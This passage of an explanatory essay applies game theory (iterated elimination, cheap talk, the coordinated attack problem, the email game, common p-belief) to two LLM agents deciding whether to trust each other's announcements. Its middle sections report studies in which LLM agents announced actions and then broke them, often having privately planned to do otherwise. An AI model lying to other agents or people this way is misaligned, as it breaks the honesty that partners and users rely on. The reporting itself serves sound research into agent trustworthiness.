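Many familiar algorithms also eliminate these strategies. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) shows that a class of algorithms drops iteratively dominated actions after finitely many rounds. This class includes regret matching, which favours the actions an agent most regrets not having played. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that the probability of playing iteratively dominated actions goes to zero for a family of reinforcement learning processes.

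However, this elimination process can take very long. In *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) studied agents that see only a noisy version of their own payoff after each round. They found games in which standard no-regret algorithms need exponentially many rounds to eliminate every iteratively dominated action, and algorithms with no swap regret do no better. One reason, visible in the table above, is that agents keep giving weight to old experience after the behaviour behind it has stopped, which delays the next step. Wu, Xu and Yao proposed an algorithm that gradually reduces the weight of old payoffs, and proved that it needs only polynomially many rounds when all agents use it.

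Their main illustration is George Akerlof's market for used cars. A car is equally likely to be good, average or bad, and only its owner knows which. Buyers value the three kinds at $1000, $500 and $0, while owners value them at $800, $400 and $0. Since an unknown car is worth $500 on average to buyers, they won't pay more, and owners of good cars leave the market. The remaining cars are worth $250 on average, so owners of average cars leave too. Buyers can learn this from what the cars they buy turn out to be worth, without thinking about the sellers' reasoning. Everyone has learned correctly, yet only worthless cars change hands, even though every good car was worth $200 more to a buyer than to its owner.

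### When experience is a good guide

Learning of this kind needs repetition, feedback and a stable game. According to *Learning and equilibrium* (2009), if players observe each other's strategies after every round, fairly simple learning rules ensure that play can settle only at an equilibrium, but if they don't, it may settle elsewhere. In games played in turns, players see only the moves actually made. If A always stops the Centipede game immediately, it never finds out whether E would have gone on.

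The other agents can change over time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that an agent may treat the others as part of a fixed environment only if they are not learning too. Dropping column c, which is strictly dominated, is safe in this respect. A new opponent or a change in the payoffs is more serious. Suppose E's company replaced its agent after round 163 with one that had other aims and always played c. A would do better with f, but its counts from earlier rounds would keep it playing d for about 270 more rounds.

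Repetition can also change what counts as a good choice. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is strictly dominated. But suppose E cooperates in the first of ten rounds and after that copies A's previous move. With van Benthem's payoffs, A gets 12 in total if it always defects and 20 if it always cooperates. The elimination for a single round therefore predicts the outcome best when agents ignore the future or keep meeting different partners. (Experiments in which LLM agents play repeated games show how far they behave like either kind of learner.)

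None of this helps A and E if they meet only once and have no history. Every step of the elimination after the first depends on what the other agent has worked out, and a single meeting gives them no experience to learn that from. Advocates of announcements are right that the agents need a source for this information, since known conjectures and inheritance both presuppose it.

But the information can be much weaker than common knowledge. Row d is A's best choice whenever A thinks E is more likely than not to play a. Column a is E's best choice whenever E gives f a probability below one quarter. A record of how the two models behaved with other partners could easily support such beliefs. Thousands of copies of an LLM agent may be running at once, so the two models may have met before A and E do, and each company can look up the statistics as the car buyer did.

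How good the record must be depends on the payoffs. If E's payoff from (f, b) were 40 instead of 4, E would have to give f a probability below one in forty before choosing a was clearly better.

Milgrom and Roberts note that some games are played by strangers without precedent and others within stable institutions, but most have imperfect precedents, so players need both reasoning and observation. Agents that set prices or bid for advertising space thousands of times a day are close to the stable case. If they see their results and each mistake is cheap, they can do without common knowledge of rationality. Two agents negotiating the sale of a company are much closer to strangers. They may get only one attempt, and they might learn little from a record of smaller deals about how the other will reason when far more is at stake. Each would want evidence about the other's reasoning in this game,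 and the other's statements about its reasoning are evidence only if there is some reason to believe them.

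## Whether AI agents' announcements can be believed

When E posts that it is weakly rational, the logic deletes every world in which this is false, because posts in the protocol are true by assumption. On a real channel, nothing makes E tell the truth. Its post is cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect E's payoff or commit E to anything, and A can't directly check it. Whether A should believe the post depends on what E could gain by sending it and on how agents like E behave after making such posts.

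### What cheap talk can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the founding model of cheap talk in 1982. In one version, an adviser knows the ideal size of an investment, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The client chooses the size and wants the ideal one, but the adviser wants 0.1 more. If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would overstate the ideal size by 0.1, so exact figures can't be credible.

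The adviser can still credibly say "small" for anything below 0.3 and "large" for anything above. The client then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the client's ideal size is 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers 0.15, and above it 0.65, so it has no reason to use the wrong word. As the adviser's interests move away from the client's, the messages become vaguer. If the adviser wants 0.25 more than the client does, no message conveys any information.

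Even when their interests are close, the client may ignore the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. The theory can therefore show that a message could be informative, but not that it will be.

Crawford and Sobel's adviser talks about a fact. For messages about what the sender is going to do, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin set out two tests in a survey article of 1996. A message is self-committing if the sender would want to act on it once the receiver believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. Aumann had shown in 1990 that a message can pass the first test and fail the second, using a game like this:

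| | E is bold | E is careful |
|---|---|---|
| A is bold | A 9, E 9 | A 0, E 8 |
| A is careful | A 8, E 0 | A 7, E 7 |

Suppose E says it will be bold. If A believes this, A should be bold too, and then E does best by keeping its word. But suppose E has decided to be careful. It gets 8 if A is bold and 7 if A is careful, so it still wants A to be bold and would still say it will be bold. Since E would say this whatever it planned to do, A learns nothing about E's plan from hearing it.

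Farrell and Rabin thought this argument had force but suspected that talk would often help the players anyway. One reason is that E may choose its action after speaking. If it then expects A to believe what it said, being bold is the better plan. Van Benthem can't give this reply, because in his model both agents have already chosen their actions when they start to post.

### Promising an action and claiming to be rational

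In the running example, E could post "I will play a" or "I am rational". Either post would lead a trusting A to play d, and A's main worry is that E has in fact chosen c, the strictly dominated column. If E has chosen c, it gets 1 if A plays d and nothing otherwise, so it also wants A to play d and has a reason to make either post. By Aumann's argument, neither post gives A any evidence against c, the column that the first round of elimination has to rule out.

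This argument does assume that an agent bad enough at the game to choose c is good at working out what to post. An agent like that might just as well post something else. How much A learns then depends on how often rational and irrational agents make the claim. Let R be the event that E is rational and m the post "I am rational". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R\mid m)=\frac{P(m\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(m\mid R)\,P(R)+P(m\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

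Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.7 that E is rational, and rational agents always claim to be rational. If irrational agents always make the same claim, A's probability after hearing it stays at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7. If irrational agents make it only half the time, A's probability rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. It reaches 1 only if irrational agents never make the claim, which is the assumption behind deleting worlds in the logic.

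Repetition helps only if each post is a fresh test. If an irrational agent decides afresh every time, with even chances, whether to claim rationality, then two claims raise A's probability to 0.90 and four raise it to 0.97. But an LLM agent that has posted a sentence once will probably post it again when the protocol asks for it. In that case the later posts add nothing, and A stays at 0.82 however long the conversation goes on. (The logic avoids this only because each agent checks the sentence against the smaller set of worlds before repeating it.)

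Raising A's probability that E is rational from 0.7 to 0.82 can change A's choice, depending on the payoffs. Assume that a rational E would play a and an irrational E would play c. With the original payoffs, A prefers d to f at either probability. If A's payoff at (f, c) were 6 instead of 2, elimination would still lead to (d, a), but at 0.7 A would choose f, expecting 1.8 from f and 1.7 from d. At 0.82, A would choose d, expecting about 1.1 from f and 1.8 from d.

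The two kinds of post also differ in what would refute them. A can compare "I will play a" with what E does. "I am rational" is harder to refute, because in the running example only playing c would contradict it. E could justify each of the other columns by some belief about A. A broken promise is also not necessarily evidence of irrationality. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects has been untruthful, but it has done what every rational player does. To keep its promise, it would have had to play a strictly dominated strategy.

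### Promises that the experimenters assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would stick to publicly announced actions. They used six games in which three, four or five players each act once. The prompt explained the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, stated which action it had announced, summarised the other players' announcements, and asked what the model would actually do. The researchers chose all the announcements and covered every combination that made a strategic difference, so that all the models faced the same cases. They asked each question five times and used the most frequent answer.

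On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Eight of the nine averaged between 54% and 68%, while Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 29%. Group size had little effect on the rate.

This is not the rate at which LLM agents lie, because the models had not made these promises themselves. The prompt told them that they had, and also instructed them to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would probably also break their own. That may be so, but an agent that chooses its own words can avoid promising what it does not mean to do. Another difficulty is that in some of the games a rational player has to break most of the promises.

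In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish costs 8 and gives a diner pleasure worth 10, while the cheap dish costs 2 and gives pleasure worth 5. In a group of three, a diner who orders the expensive dish gains 5 in pleasure and pays 2 more, whatever the others order, so ordering the cheap dish is strictly dominated. In Public Goods, each player has five tokens and may put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. With three players, a player gets back half a token for each one contributed, so contributing anything is strictly dominated too.

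One can work out from this how often an agent would break its word if it always played the dominant action. It would break every promise to order the cheap dish, which is half the cases, and every promise to contribute at least one token, which is five sixths of them. The table compares this with what some of the models did in groups of three:

| | Promises broken, Diner's Dilemma | Promises broken, Public Goods |
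|---|---|---|
| An agent that always plays the dominant action | 50% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B | 33% | 0% |
| An agent that always keeps its word | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash broke promises exactly as often as a player who never chooses a strictly dominated strategy would. This is evidence against their truthfulness and, if anything, for their rationality. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in Public Goods, including promises to give away all five tokens. A could therefore believe its announcements but could not rely on it to avoid dominated strategies, which the elimination requires. Llama-3.3-70B broke promises in the opposite direction from GPT-5, ordering the cheap dish whenever the researchers had it announce the expensive one.

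In the game Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. The best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others. An agent that trusted the others and matched the lowest effort they had announced would break its own promise in about 83% of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash broke theirs at that rate, whatever the group size. This suggests that they relied on the others' announcements while ignoring their own, whereas the logic requires agents to be truthful as well as trusting.

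Shi and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.1, to grade the written reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. For most of the nine models, the reasoning in the majority of these cases showed little or no awareness that the agent was breaking its word. They conclude that the usual fault is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. The prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, though, so a model's silence about the promise is weak evidence that it had overlooked it. (Whether written reasoning shows what a model actually computes is a separate difficulty.)

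### Promises that the agents made themselves

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the group let agents choose their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, before choosing what to do. After each round, they saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of model and game.

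In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, the agents broke this share of their announcements:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
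| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

A model's honesty varies from game to game, so A can infer little about how truthful E's model will be in one game from its record in another. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, was the most reliable of the three models when sharing a fishing lake in the Tragedy of the Commons, but the least reliable in the other five games.

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the differences in truthfulness between games partly follow the theory of cheap talk. Both models were most truthful in Weakest Link, where a promise of high effort is self-committing because anyone who expects the others to make a high effort wants to match it. A promise to order the cheap dish is not self-committing, since a diner wants the expensive one even if everybody believes the promise.

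A broken announcement is not always a lie, because an agent may change its mind after hearing the others. The agents' private plans help to distinguish lies from changes of mind. In the groups with a single model, about four fifths of all broken announcements came from agents that had already planned a different action from the one they announced. In the worst cases, such as the Diner's Dilemma for GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, nearly all did. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where every player loses 5 if nobody volunteers, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements contradicted its earlier plan. Once another agent has offered to volunteer, a player does better by not volunteering, so many of GPT-5.2's broken announcements there may have been sensible changes of mind.

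Since A and E meet only once, the first round matters most to them. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, all three models broke between 89% and 100% of their announcements. They often broke fewer in later rounds, but not always because their behaviour had improved. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second because its agents stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They ordered the expensive one throughout and earned 2 per round.

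Something similar happened in Public Goods, where GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements to breaking 5%. By then its agents were earning almost exactly the 5 tokens that players get when nobody contributes. Claude Opus 4.6 became about as truthful, but its earnings rose to 6.07 tokens, so its agents were contributing about two tokens each on average. Both models' announcements had become fairly reliable, but a listener who inferred from this that both would play the dominant action of contributing nothing would have been wrong about Claude Opus 4.6.

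### The same broken promise in opposite directions

The difference between truthfulness and rationality is clearest in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements and Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98%. The GPT agents said they would order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents did the reverse.

With five diners, the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's pleasure and 1.2 to its share of the bill, so ordering it leaves the diner 3.8 better off whatever the others do. Each GPT agent chose this dominant action. If A had ignored everything they said and assumed only that they would not play a strictly dominated strategy, it would have predicted their choices perfectly. The same assumption would have been wrong about the Llama agents in almost every round.

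Yet the Llama agents earned 2.99 per round, close to the 3 that diners get when all of them order the cheap dish, while the GPT agents earned the equilibrium payoff of 2. Cooperation can make sense when a game repeats, so it might justify the Llama agents' orders, but it would not explain why they announced the opposite. They also ordered the cheap dish almost every time in the first round, before there was anything to reciprocate.

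Llama-4-Maverick's behavior in the El Farol Bar game is a stronger reason to doubt its rationality. An agent that goes to the bar gets 10 if fewer than half the agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home gets nothing. In round after round, the Llama agents announced that they would go and then all stayed home. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.14, where 1 means that the other will definitely defect or lie. An agent that expected the others to break their promise to go should have gone and gotten 10. Staying home was therefore irrational in the ordinary sense, given what these agents reported believing about each other.

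Announcements this predictable still carry little information. If E always says that it will go and always stays home, A can predict from E's past behaviour that E will stay home, and hearing the announcement again adds nothing to that prediction.

### Agents that read announcements differently

A and E come from different companies, so the groups that mixed models are closer to their situation. Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and had the Llama agent announce first. It earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, the Llama agent earned 0.02 and the others 2.62. Both gaps lasted from the first round through the tenth.

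Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models interpret announcements. Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, and ordered the cheap dish when the others said they would. GPT and Claude behaved as if announcements were cheap talk, and ordered the expensive dish regardless. When Llama announced last, and so had more of the others' promises to rely on, its earnings fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents.

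The gaps are clear, but the explanation for them is less certain. The researchers measured how far agents followed announcements by counting how often one agent's action matched what another had announced. In a group with four Claude agents, Llama's actions matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' actions matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. If matching shows trust, the Claude agents were more trusting than Llama. But an action can match an announcement by accident, for instance when one agent announces the expensive dish and the other would have ordered it anyway. And when two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llama agents came out ahead by 2.85 per round, which the explanation would not lead us to expect.

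However, the other agents' words or behaviour influenced what Llama ordered. In all-Llama groups, Llama agents ordered the cheap dish almost every time. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the earnings imply that a lone Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about three rounds out of ten among GPT agents and about half the rounds among Claude agents.

GPT and Claude agents had no such trouble with each other, since both ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. Harmful misreadings occurred mostly in games where one agent's trust directly benefits the others. In Weakest Link the gaps were small, because an agent that slacks off lowers everyone's reward, including its own.

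Apt and Zvesper required listeners to know which standard of rationality each speaker has in mind. The mixed groups suggest that A and E must each also know whether the other regards its announcement as binding. If E says "I am rational" only because the protocol calls for it, and A takes it as a commitment, A will delete worlds that E never meant to rule out. Shi and colleagues did not test whether explicit instructions about what an announcement means would remove such misunderstandings. The two companies could easily test this before they let their agents negotiate.

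### Talk that changes play without being credible

Even announcements that deserve no belief can affect what agents do. In laboratory experiments with people, senders often reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts, and receivers sometimes trust them too much. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether talk affects the behavior of four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played one of four two-player games for ten rounds. In half of the 19,200 pairings, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before acting in each round. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business matter or as international relations.

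They measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, 71 showed a statistically significant reduction in switching and five showed a significant increase. Much of the average reduction came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which alternated between the two actions in more than 90% of rounds without messages. The other two, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3, switched less without messages, and messages reduced their switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

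Less switching might look like better reasoning. In the game Harmony, action A pays 5 or 3, depending on what the partner does, and action B pays 1 or 0, so B is strictly dominated. Without messages, Qwen switched actions in 99.8% of rounds, so it chose B about half the time. With messages, it switched in 9.3% of rounds, and action A became more common across the four models.

But messages also made action A more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where A means cooperating and is strictly dominated. In each of the four games, talk raised the share of A by between 18 and 24 percentage points, and payoffs rose as well. The agents had settled on the cooperative-sounding action whether or not it was dominated, which often left both of them better off, but they had not become better at avoiding dominated strategies. Talk therefore brought them closer to the result of elimination in Harmony and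 moved them further from it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The effect depends only partly on what the partner says. Lorè and colleagues took recorded games and recalculated the agents' choices with a different message in the latest round. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. Qwen's own message, presented as if it came from the partner, reduced it by 13.1 points, although it gave Qwen no new information about its partner. For Falcon, filler worked about as well as the real message.

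These are small models, and larger ones may pay closer attention to what a message says. But all four interpreted messages in light of the partner's last move. When the researchers replaced a cooperative message with a self-interested one, Gemma's expected switching moved by about 12 points in one direction if the partner had just played A, and by about 24 points in the other direction if it had just played B. Agents A and E meet only once, and before then neither has done anything that could help the other interpret its posts.

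## Whether an announcement can become common knowledge between separate agents

Suppose A and E never post anything false, and each is sure of this about the other. If E posts that it is rational and the post reaches A, A can learn that this is true. For the post to become common knowledge, A and E must also know that it arrived, know that the other knows this, and so on. This is hard to achieve on a network that can lose or delay messages.

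### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s through a story about two generals. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and he may get lost or be captured. On this night, the messenger gets through every time.

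The northern general sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and the southern general receives it. The northern general doesn't know that it arrived, so he can't count on the southern general and won't attack. The southern general therefore sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it arrived, and he knows that the northern general won't attack without it. If the northern general confirms the confirmation, he again doesn't know whether his message arrived.

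No number of confirmations solves this. Suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack after k + 1 delivered messages, but no plan could do it with k. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him. That message was therefore unnecessary, and k messages would have been enough, contrary to the assumption. The same argument removes every message until none are left, and then the southern general has never heard of the attack.

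According to Halpern and Moses, the result holds because a plan can guarantee a joint attack only if the attack is common knowledge when it happens, and each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* gives their general theorem that where communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge without any communication. So if posts can get lost, A and E can't gain common knowledge of their rationality by posting, even if every post happens to arrive.

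### Three posts are enough for the running example

A and E may not need common knowledge, however. Halpern and Moses point out that tasks differ in how many levels of knowledge they require. If k children are muddy, it is enough that "someone is muddy" is mutual knowledge of level k, whereas no finite level is enough for the generals. The running example is like the puzzle of the muddy children, and three delivered posts solve it:

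1. E posts that it is rational. When A receives this, it rules out c and drops f.
2. A replies that it is rational and has received E's post. When E receives this, it knows that A has dropped f, so it drops b.
3. E confirms. When A receives this, it knows that E has dropped b, so it drops e.

E never learns whether its last post arrived, but this doesn't matter. After elimination, column a is E's best choice whatever A does next, because it gives E a higher payoff than b against both d and e. The generals never reach such a point, because attacking is a good idea only if the other general attacks too. A finite game with more rounds of elimination would take more posts, but always a finite number.

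### What a shared channel changes

Halpern and Moses compare processors that each have their own memory with processors that share one. If everything the processors know comes from the shared memory, the levels of knowledge are equivalent, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge among them all. In a network where each processor has its own memory, the levels remain distinct.

Guaranteed delivery does not turn such a network into a shared memory. Suppose every post arrives either immediately or after one second, and nobody can tell which. One second after posting, E can be sure that A has the post. But when A receives it, E may have only just sent it, so A must wait another second to be sure that E is sure. Each further pair of levels of knowledge takes at least another second, so the agents never reach all the levels that common knowledge requires. If delays have no upper limit,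 waiting never makes E sure that A has the post. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* states that in this case it never becomes common knowledge that any message has arrived, however many do.

A common clock would help. If E's post includes its sending time, and everyone knows that posts arrive within a second, its contents become common knowledge one second after that time. But in practice, two computers' clocks never agree exactly. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical systems cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense, because it has to arise for everyone at the same instant. They define weaker states that such systems can often reach, in which everyone comes to know something within a fixed period, or eventually. These are good enough for A and E if they exchange posts in the morning and submit their choices in the afternoon, though lost posts are a more serious problem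 than late ones.

### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game, now known as the electronic mail game, in which agents that maximize expected payoff do no better than the generals, who insist on certainty.

In a simplified version, A and E can each launch a joint project or hold back. An agent that holds back gets 0. An agent that launches gets 1 if conditions are good and the other agent also launches, and otherwise loses 2. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and only A can see which. If they are good, A's computer sends E's computer a message, E's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. When conditions are good, the computers send about a hundred messages on average. Each agent sees how many messages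 its own computer has sent and then decides whether to launch.

Launching is worthwhile only if the other agent is more than two-thirds likely to launch. If E has received nothing, conditions are almost certainly bad, so E holds. If A's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation, either the message was lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that E has received nothing and is holding, so A holds too.

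If E has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more, it is in the same position. Its confirmation was probably lost, in which case A is holding, so E should hold too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. An agent whose computer has sent fifty messages still holds, because the other agent probably stopped one step earlier, where it would hold. So A and E never launch, even though they usually both know that conditions are good, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

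### Lederman's challenge

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, thinks that the usual conclusion, that coordination of this kind requires common knowledge and that coming close does not help, gets rational behavior wrong. In experiments with similar set-ups, many people choose the equivalent of attacking after a few messages, which also seems sensible. A general who has just received his fourth message might reason that the other general must have received three, that anyone sensible would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too. He could reason this way while knowing that they don't have common knowledge.

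Lederman traces the standard result to an assumption about rationality. In his model, a general is rational if he attacks only when he believes that the other will attack. A general who attacks also believes that he is attacking. If both generals meet these conditions and commonly believe that they do, then whenever they attack, they commonly believe that they are attacking. Each believes that both will attack, that the other believes this too because he is rational, and so on.

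This conclusion no longer follows if their rationality is only mutually believed to some finite level, however high. Lederman proves this with a chain of possible worlds. In the world at one end, one general attacks without believing that the other will. In worlds far enough from that end, both generals attack, both are rational, and they mutually believe in each other's rationality to any chosen finite level. They lack common belief in it only because the chain still connects them to the world with the irrational attack. Lederman concludes that people can coordinate rationally in such situations because they lack common belief in one another's rationality.

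One could restore the paradox by stipulating that the generals have common belief in their rationality. Lederman accepts that they then couldn't attack, but denies that this is a paradox, because being rational doesn't require having common belief in rationality. This result is awkward for the announcement proposal, because if A and E already had common knowledge of their rationality when they came to the mail game, they would always hold back. Two agents with some doubts about each other might launch and be better off.

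The best reply is that these doubts would have to be large. Consider the earliest point in the exchange of messages at which a rational agent launches. It assigns a probability of just over one half to the other agent being one step behind, where a rational agent would hold. Even if the other is certain to launch when one step ahead, the probability that it launches reaches two thirds only if it has about a one in three chance of launching when one step behind. Perhaps people expect this much rashness from each other, but between agents with a reputation for rarely making mistakes, Rubinstein's result would stand.

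Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, offers a different reply. He reserves common knowledge for ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind, so models of them do not predict what ordinary people do. He uses the same distinction against the sailboat argument in Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017). He thinks ideally rational observers would know how the mast looks to each other. LLM agents are not ideally rational either, but unlike people looking at a sailboat, two agents that receive the same text receive exactly the same characters. They therefore have no margin of error in what they see, though they may have one in how they interpret it.

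### How much belief is enough

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a different approximation to common knowledge in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. This definition keeps all the infinitely many levels of common knowledge but relaxes the certainty required at each.

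For the running example, common p-belief in rationality is enough if p is above 3/4. "Rational" here again means maximizing expected payoff. If $p_A$ and $p_E$ are the agents' probabilities for each other's actions, the payoff table gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
EU_A(d)-EU_A(f) &\ge 1-2\,p_A(c)\\
EU_E(a)-EU_E(b) &\ge 1-4\,p_E(f)\\
EU_A(d)-EU_A(e) &= 2\,\big(p_A(a)-p_A(b)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

So A drops f if c has a probability below 1/2, E drops b if f has a probability below 1/4, and A drops e if a is likelier than b. Common p-belief delivers these conditions in turn:

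1. A believes with probability at least p that E is rational. A rational E never plays c, so A gives c a probability below 1/4 and drops f.
2. E believes with probability at least p that A has the belief in step 1 and is itself rational. E therefore gives f a probability below 1/4 and drops b.
3. A believes with probability at least p that E has reached step 2 and will play a. A therefore thinks a likelier than b and drops e.

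An agent knows whether it is rational, so if A believes with probability p that both agents are rational, A is rational. Step 2 therefore doesn't have to add up separate doubts about A's rationality and A's beliefs. The doubts also don't accumulate from one step to the next, because as long as the probability of f is below 1/4, E drops b entirely, just as it would if it were certain that A wouldn't play f.

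In the mail game, after fifty messages each, the agents are certain of dozens of levels of knowledge. The next level depends on whether an agent's last message arrived, and the agent puts the odds of that at slightly worse than even. It is therefore never common p-belief that conditions are good for any p of 1/2 or more, and launching requires a p of two thirds.

The automatic confirmations cause this problem. Suppose A's computer sends only one message and E's computer does not reply. If the message arrives, E is certain that it did and A is 99% sure, so its arrival is common 0.99-belief. If A launches whenever it has sent the message and E launches whenever it has received it, A's expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97, and neither agent has a reason to do anything else. Holding back is also an equilibrium, so each agent must also expect the other to launch. Even so, for coordination,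 one post on a reliable channel without receipts brings the agents closer to common knowledge than a hundred messages that each require a reply.

### When a statement reaches only some of the agents

With more than two agents, it also matters which agents receive each message together. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) studies players who at first know only their own preferences and can truthfully tell them to certain groups. Whatever a player tells a group becomes common knowledge in that group. The paper assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge from the start, so they only need to announce their preferences.

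In a version of one of their games, three agents must each choose a new or an old file format. Ana's agent prefers the new format whatever the others do. Ben's agent wants to match Ana's, and Cleo's agent wants to match Ben's. If each agent sends its preferences to both of the others in a single message, all three choose the new format, because Ana's agent rules out the old one, then Ben's does, then Cleo's.

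Now suppose the agents can talk only in pairs. Ana's agent tells each of the others separately that it prefers the new format, and Ben's agent tells Cleo's that it wants to match Ana's. Cleo's agent now knows everybody's preferences, but it doesn't know that Ben's agent has heard from Ana's, so it can't rule out that Ben's agent will choose the old format. It therefore can't eliminate the old format for itself, even though it knows the same facts about preferences as when every message went to everyone.

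In this model, Ben's agent can't tell Cleo's agent what it heard from Ana's agent, because players may only report their own preferences. Witzel and colleagues suggest relaxing this restriction in future work, which would solve the problem by letting Ben's agent forward the message. The same reasoning implies that an agent should announce its rationality in one post to everyone instead of writing to each partner separately.

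Agents may also learn about each other by observation. *Who Observes Whom* (FayazBakhsh and Fazli, 2026) analyzes games in which each player sees the strategies of certain others before choosing its own, and everyone knows who sees whom. The possible outcomes are the rationalizable ones when no player sees another's strategy, and the Nash equilibria when every player sees all the others' strategies. The model again assumes common knowledge of rationality.

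With two players, one link has a large effect. Suppose E can see A's strategy in Battle of the Sexes, where announcements of rationality ruled out nothing. A knows that E will choose the best reply to whatever A does, so A must expect E to play a if A has chosen c, and b if A has chosen d. This rules out the two mismatched outcomes unless A randomizes. In general, the observed player is left with exactly the strategies it could play in a Nash equilibrium, even though it can't see the other player's strategy. This is because it can no longer justify a choice by supposing that the other player has misjudged it.

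An algorithm can find a possible outcome in polynomial time if there are no links, but even one link makes the problem as hard as a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving this class.

### What a shared transcript provides

Developers of multi-agent LLM systems often give the agents a shared transcript that they all write to and read from. This is about as close as such agents get to a shared memory. The transcript fixes the wording and order of the messages, and the agents don't have to confirm receipt. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, accordingly treat whatever enters the public stream as common knowledge among the agents.

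Halpern and Moses's result about shared memory applies only if the agents' knowledge is based on what is in that memory. An LLM agent bases its choice on its context, the text the model receives as input for its next output. The software around the model assembles this text, and may fail to fetch the latest posts, cut the oldest ones to save space or replace them with a summary. E's post can therefore be in the shared transcript but missing from A's context. Even if A has the whole transcript, A may not know whether E has it too. Xie and colleagues report that the same group of agents may end up acting together in a very different way after a slight change to a prompt, to the random sampling of outputs or to how much of the context gets cut.

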